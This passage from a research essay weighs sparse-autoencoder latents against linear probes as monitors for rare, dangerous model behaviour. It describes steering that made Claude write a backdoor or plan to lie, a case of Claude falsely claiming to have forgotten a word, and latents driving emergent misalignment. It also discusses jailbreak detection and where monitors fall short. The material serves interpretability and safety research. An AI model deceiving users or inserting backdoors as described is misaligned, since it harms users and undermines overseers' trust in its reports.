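The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure, up to 77%, for a deliberately poor autoencoder with 13 active latents. In 17 of its 22 matched pairs the latent never fired, but only one of those pairs met the 0.90 standard. Most of the silent latents didn't fire because other latents filled the 13 active places. In a more tightly controlled rerun, 18 features met the standard. The latents for three of them never fired, in each case because the directions were opposite.

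Bal also tested a published autoencoder for GPT-2 Small on 83 concepts, each defined by eight prompts that contained the concept and eight that did not. Only seven concepts had a latent with a similarity of at least 0.5 to the concept's estimated direction, and one of those seven latents never fired. This sample is too small to estimate a rate, and the directions were rough estimates.

The silent latents in the toy network still worked for steering, which means setting a latent's value by hand. Giving them a negative value selectively strengthened the feature they had failed to detect. A latent that steers a behaviour successfully may therefore still fail to detect it. A simple check is to run the encoder on known examples and count how often the latent fires, but researchers may have few examples of a rare and dangerous behaviour.

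### Safety-related latents in language models

The best-known examples come from 2024, when Templeton and colleagues found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet for topics including security vulnerabilities, backdoors, scam emails, biological weapons, flattery, manipulation and treacherous turns. They mainly wrote prompts about a topic and looked for latents that those prompts activated, often excluding latents that contrasting prompts also activated. This means they were mostly looking for concepts they already had in mind.

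Steering changed Claude's behaviour in the expected direction. Raising the backdoor latent made it write a backdoor, and raising a latent for secrecy to five times its highest observed value made it plan to lie to the user. In another test, the researchers asked Claude to forget a word, and it claimed to have done so, although it can't. A latent for inner conflict was active just before the reply. Raising that latent, or one for honesty, made Claude admit that it still knew the word.

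These latents would make poor alarms without further work, because they respond to a topic whether or not the model is misbehaving. The one for treacherous turns fires on text about companies that break their promises after a takeover. If discussions of betrayal make up one token in 10,000, an alarm based on even a perfectly accurate betrayal latent would have the false-alarm rate from the example above. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies is different from lying, and that their work doesn't show that any of the latents are useful for safety.

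They also found it hard to measure how reliably a latent fires when its concept is present, but easier to check whether the concept is present when the latent fires. A monitor for dangerous behaviour needs to be reliable in both respects.

Someone who reads only the most strongly activated latents can miss important ones. Templeton and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Latents for the Los Angeles Lakers and California were among the five with the largest effect on the answer, but they ranked only 70th and 97th by activation. Correcting for shrinkage would not solve this problem, because how strongly a latent activates does not determine how much it affects the output.

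Research on emergent misalignment links latents more closely to actual misbehaviour. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated areas. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, identified a "toxic persona" latent that was the most effective at steering the original model towards misalignment. In the pretraining data, this latent activated most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters.

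*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar latents in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning that caused misalignment strengthened latents for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened some related to safety and to the assistant's identity. Steering a single latent made an aligned model give misaligned responses up to 62% of the time. Steering could also bring misaligned models almost back to their original rate of misaligned responses. The researchers searched a million web documents for text linked to these latents and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

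These cases are encouraging because a rare behaviour may be detectable through a common feature it depends on. The behaviour was new, but the features behind it probably weren't rare, since stories about villains are common in pretraining data and give an autoencoder plenty of examples to learn from. However, the researchers already knew which models were misaligned, so their results are better evidence that latents can help explain a known problem than that a monitor would have noticed it first.

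### Detecting harmful intent with latents and with probes

When researchers already have examples of a behaviour, they can train a probe directly on the model's activations, without an autoencoder. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared probing with and without an autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B, where the task was to recognise prompts in which the user wants something harmful. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get around a model's refusals, and some looked harmful but were not. The training set had 4,046 examples. A further test set of 3,850 came from different sources and used jailbreaks absent from the training set.

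Linear probes on the raw activations were almost perfect even on the new kinds of prompt. The best single latent did worse. Classifiers that used five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but less accurate than the linear probes on unfamiliar ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought a few meaningful latents would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training set.

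Part of the problem was that the autoencoder's training data had not included the model's own conversations. Further training on such conversations clearly improved the latents but did not close the gap. Probes on the autoencoder's full reconstruction were only slightly worse than probes on the raw activations, so the autoencoder had preserved most of the relevant information, but not in one latent, or a few, that generalised well.

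The latents did help in one way. They showed that, in an early version of the data, only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a classifier could have succeeded by looking for question marks. Smith and colleagues corrected this and other formatting differences before the comparison, which also helped the linear probes. The comparison therefore slightly understates how useful the autoencoder was.

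Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader test on 113 classification tasks. For each task, they chose the best method on validation data and measured it on separate test data, with and without latent-based classifiers among the options. With plenty of balanced data, a latent-based classifier was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including these classifiers slightly lowered the average test result. Including them also didn't help on average with as few as two training examples or when positives were rare. Replacing logistic regression with a latent-based classifier didn't help when labels were wrong.

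One of their examples shows how a latent with a clear meaning can fail to fire. A latent for living rooms identified English texts containing the phrase "living room" almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one.) When the researchers translated the texts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, because the latent did not fire on the French phrase at all. By contrast, Templeton and colleagues' latent for the Golden Gate Bridge fired strongly in every language they tried. Someone who read only English examples couldn't have told which of the two latents would generalise to other languages.

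We can learn little from these experiments about truly rare behaviours, whichever method does better. Kantamneni and colleagues' rarest positives made up 5% of the examples, and their average test set had 1,945 examples. A detector that raises one false alarm per 10,000 negatives would usually raise none on a test set of that size. A high AUC can also hide poor detection at that false-alarm rate. If the scores for positive and negative examples follow normal curves of the same width, a detector with an AUC of 0.99 catches only a third of the positives at that rate.

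Other results favour autoencoders. Mallagundla and Patel cite a study in which latents beat raw activations at classifying unsafe content. They also cite work at the Japanese company Rakuten, where latent-based classifiers trained on artificial examples detected personal data in real traffic better than other probes did. Goodfire, in its own account of the Rakuten work, argues that earlier evaluations may have underestimated latents because they used mostly clean labels and familiar data. This objection applies less to Kantamneni and colleagues, who tested wrong labels and unfamiliar data.

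Mallagundla and Patel's own experiment suggests that latents can save computation. They trained small networks to assign one of seven business topics to each token as Gemma 3 generates it. The networks took 150 latents from each of ten layers as input. Networks given the raw activations had to be several times larger to reach the same accuracy. However, each topic appeared in more than a third of the conversations, so the experiment didn't test rare concepts.

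### Failures in robots

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, by Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), is a useful test because a robot's failures are easy to observe. The researchers trained autoencoders with an L1 penalty on three networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements. They gave a latent a name, such as "gripper closing next", only if that description was true almost every time the latent fired. They then tested the names on new attempts.

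Their monitor records whether each named latent is on, what share of recent time it has been on, and how often it has switched, but not how strong its activation is. Shrinkage therefore affects the monitor only by turning a latent off completely.

For one network in simulation, the researchers moved objects until 30% of attempts failed. The monitor caught 99% of the failures and raised a false alarm on 3% of successful attempts. A monitor on the raw activations caught 95%, with false alarms on 6%. Their AUCs were almost identical, at 0.991 and 0.988. On the other networks, the main versions of the two monitors also performed about equally well in most tests.

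At these rates, about 93% of the named-latent monitor's alarms are real. If only one attempt in a million failed, a monitor with the same error rates would raise about 30,000 false alarms for every real one.

On a physical robot, the results were much weaker. The AUCs were 0.70 and 0.60 on two tasks, compared with 0.74 and 0.61 for the raw activations, and none was clearly distinguishable from chance. The operator stopped each failing attempt within about two seconds, so the recordings contained little of the failure. The best version of the monitor detected 8 of 11 failures on the first task. On the second task, stacking cups, it detected every attempt that failed on the second cup but none that failed on the first, because those attempts ended before reaching any state it had learned to detect.

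Knowing what the latents mean did not always lead to a correct explanation. For another network in simulation, a language model used the record of active latents to diagnose failures, and it named the right type in only 15 of 48 cases. The available concepts didn't distinguish every stage at which an attempt could fail.

### Which failures come from the penalty?

The failures described so far have several causes, and researchers have traced only some of them to the sparsity penalty:

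| Failure | Main cause | Role of the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Weak occurrences are missing from the code | Strength below the cut-off | Direct |
| A general latent stays off in special cases | Absorption | Direct, under both L1 and L0 |
| A rare concept has no latent | Few examples, limited dictionary | Small |
| Latents in Bal's good autoencoder never fire | Features in opposite directions | None |
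| Latents in Bal's poor autoencoder never fire | Mostly competition for k places | None from L1; the selection rule is responsible |
| The living-room latent misses French | Not established | Unknown |
| Latents capture harmful intent poorly | Partly the training data | Unknown |

The best evidence on the last two rows comes from Kantamneni and colleagues, who compared eight autoencoder designs, from the original L1 version to Matryoshka. Newer designs gave slightly better classifiers, but the improvement was not statistically significant, so changing the form of the penalty is unlikely to close the gap with linear probes.

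The level of sparsity mattered more. Dictionaries with a higher L0 gave better classifiers, which fits the earlier evidence that many published autoencoders are too sparse. Dictionary width made little difference, probably because most concepts in these tasks were common enough for even a small dictionary to cover.

Smith and colleagues consider two broad explanations for their results on harmful intent. The model may represent harmful intent as one concept that the autoencoder failed to learn. Or the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe succeeds by combining many signals and the autoencoder is working as intended. A better penalty could help only in the first case.

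### Can autoencoders find behaviours that nobody is looking for?

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the negative and positive results concern different tasks. The negative results come from detecting or steering with a concept chosen in advance, and the positive ones from searching for unknown concepts, such as what makes people click on a headline. A probe should do better than a dictionary on a known concept, because the dictionary's code is computed from the activations and can't contain more information than they do. But nobody can train a probe for a behaviour they haven't thought of, whereas a dictionary provides a list of candidates.

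A member of the DeepMind team, replying to comments on the harmful-intent results, agreed that discovery was the most promising use but still saw the gap between latents and probes as a bad sign, because latents that captured the right concepts should at least have come close. The gap matters for discovery too, since a dictionary without a clean latent for harmful intent would have been of limited help to someone who had never thought to look for it.

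Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, replied that these experiments don't test the quality of a dictionary. Even if every latent matched a real concept and no concept were missing, a classifier that uses only a few latents might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. On this view, the experiments refute the idea that using only a few latents makes a classifier generalise better. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the living-room latent failed to fire on French.

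Marks also thinks discovering unexpected problems accounts for only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability, and that most of the value lies in overseeing a model's reasoning when no available data isolate the part of interest. For example, a model might tell people what it believes, or what it thinks they believe. A probe can't learn the difference from examples in which the two always agree, but a person who understands the latents might be able to tell them apart. Another participant doubted that this would often matter in practice, since researchers could put the same effort into creating better examples.

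Simpler methods can also compete at discovery. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game, an exercise in finding a model's hidden objective. Marks later acknowledged that semantic search, which finds text with a similar meaning, was a good alternative to autoencoders, and concluded that training data are easier to understand without interpretability tools than the team had realised. Semantic search needs access to the training data, which an outside investigator may not have. Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary probes could reveal some of the data-set flaws that latents had revealed.

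Peng and colleagues' distinction convincingly describes what each tool does best, but their main examples of discovery don't involve very rare concepts. A concept has to appear in many headlines before anyone can tell that it predicts clicks. For a behaviour that nobody has anticipated and that occurs once in 100 million tokens, an autoencoder has the clearest advantage over a probe but is also least likely to have a suitable latent.

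Researchers can use the two tools in sequence. Once a latent has led them to a behaviour, they can write or generate examples of it and train a probe, which doesn't depend on the latent's cut-off or on shrinkage. Mallagundla and Patel cite evidence that probes trained on artificial examples can work on real conversations. The first step requires the dictionary to have a latent for the behaviour itself or, as with the toxic persona, for something more common that the behaviour relies on.
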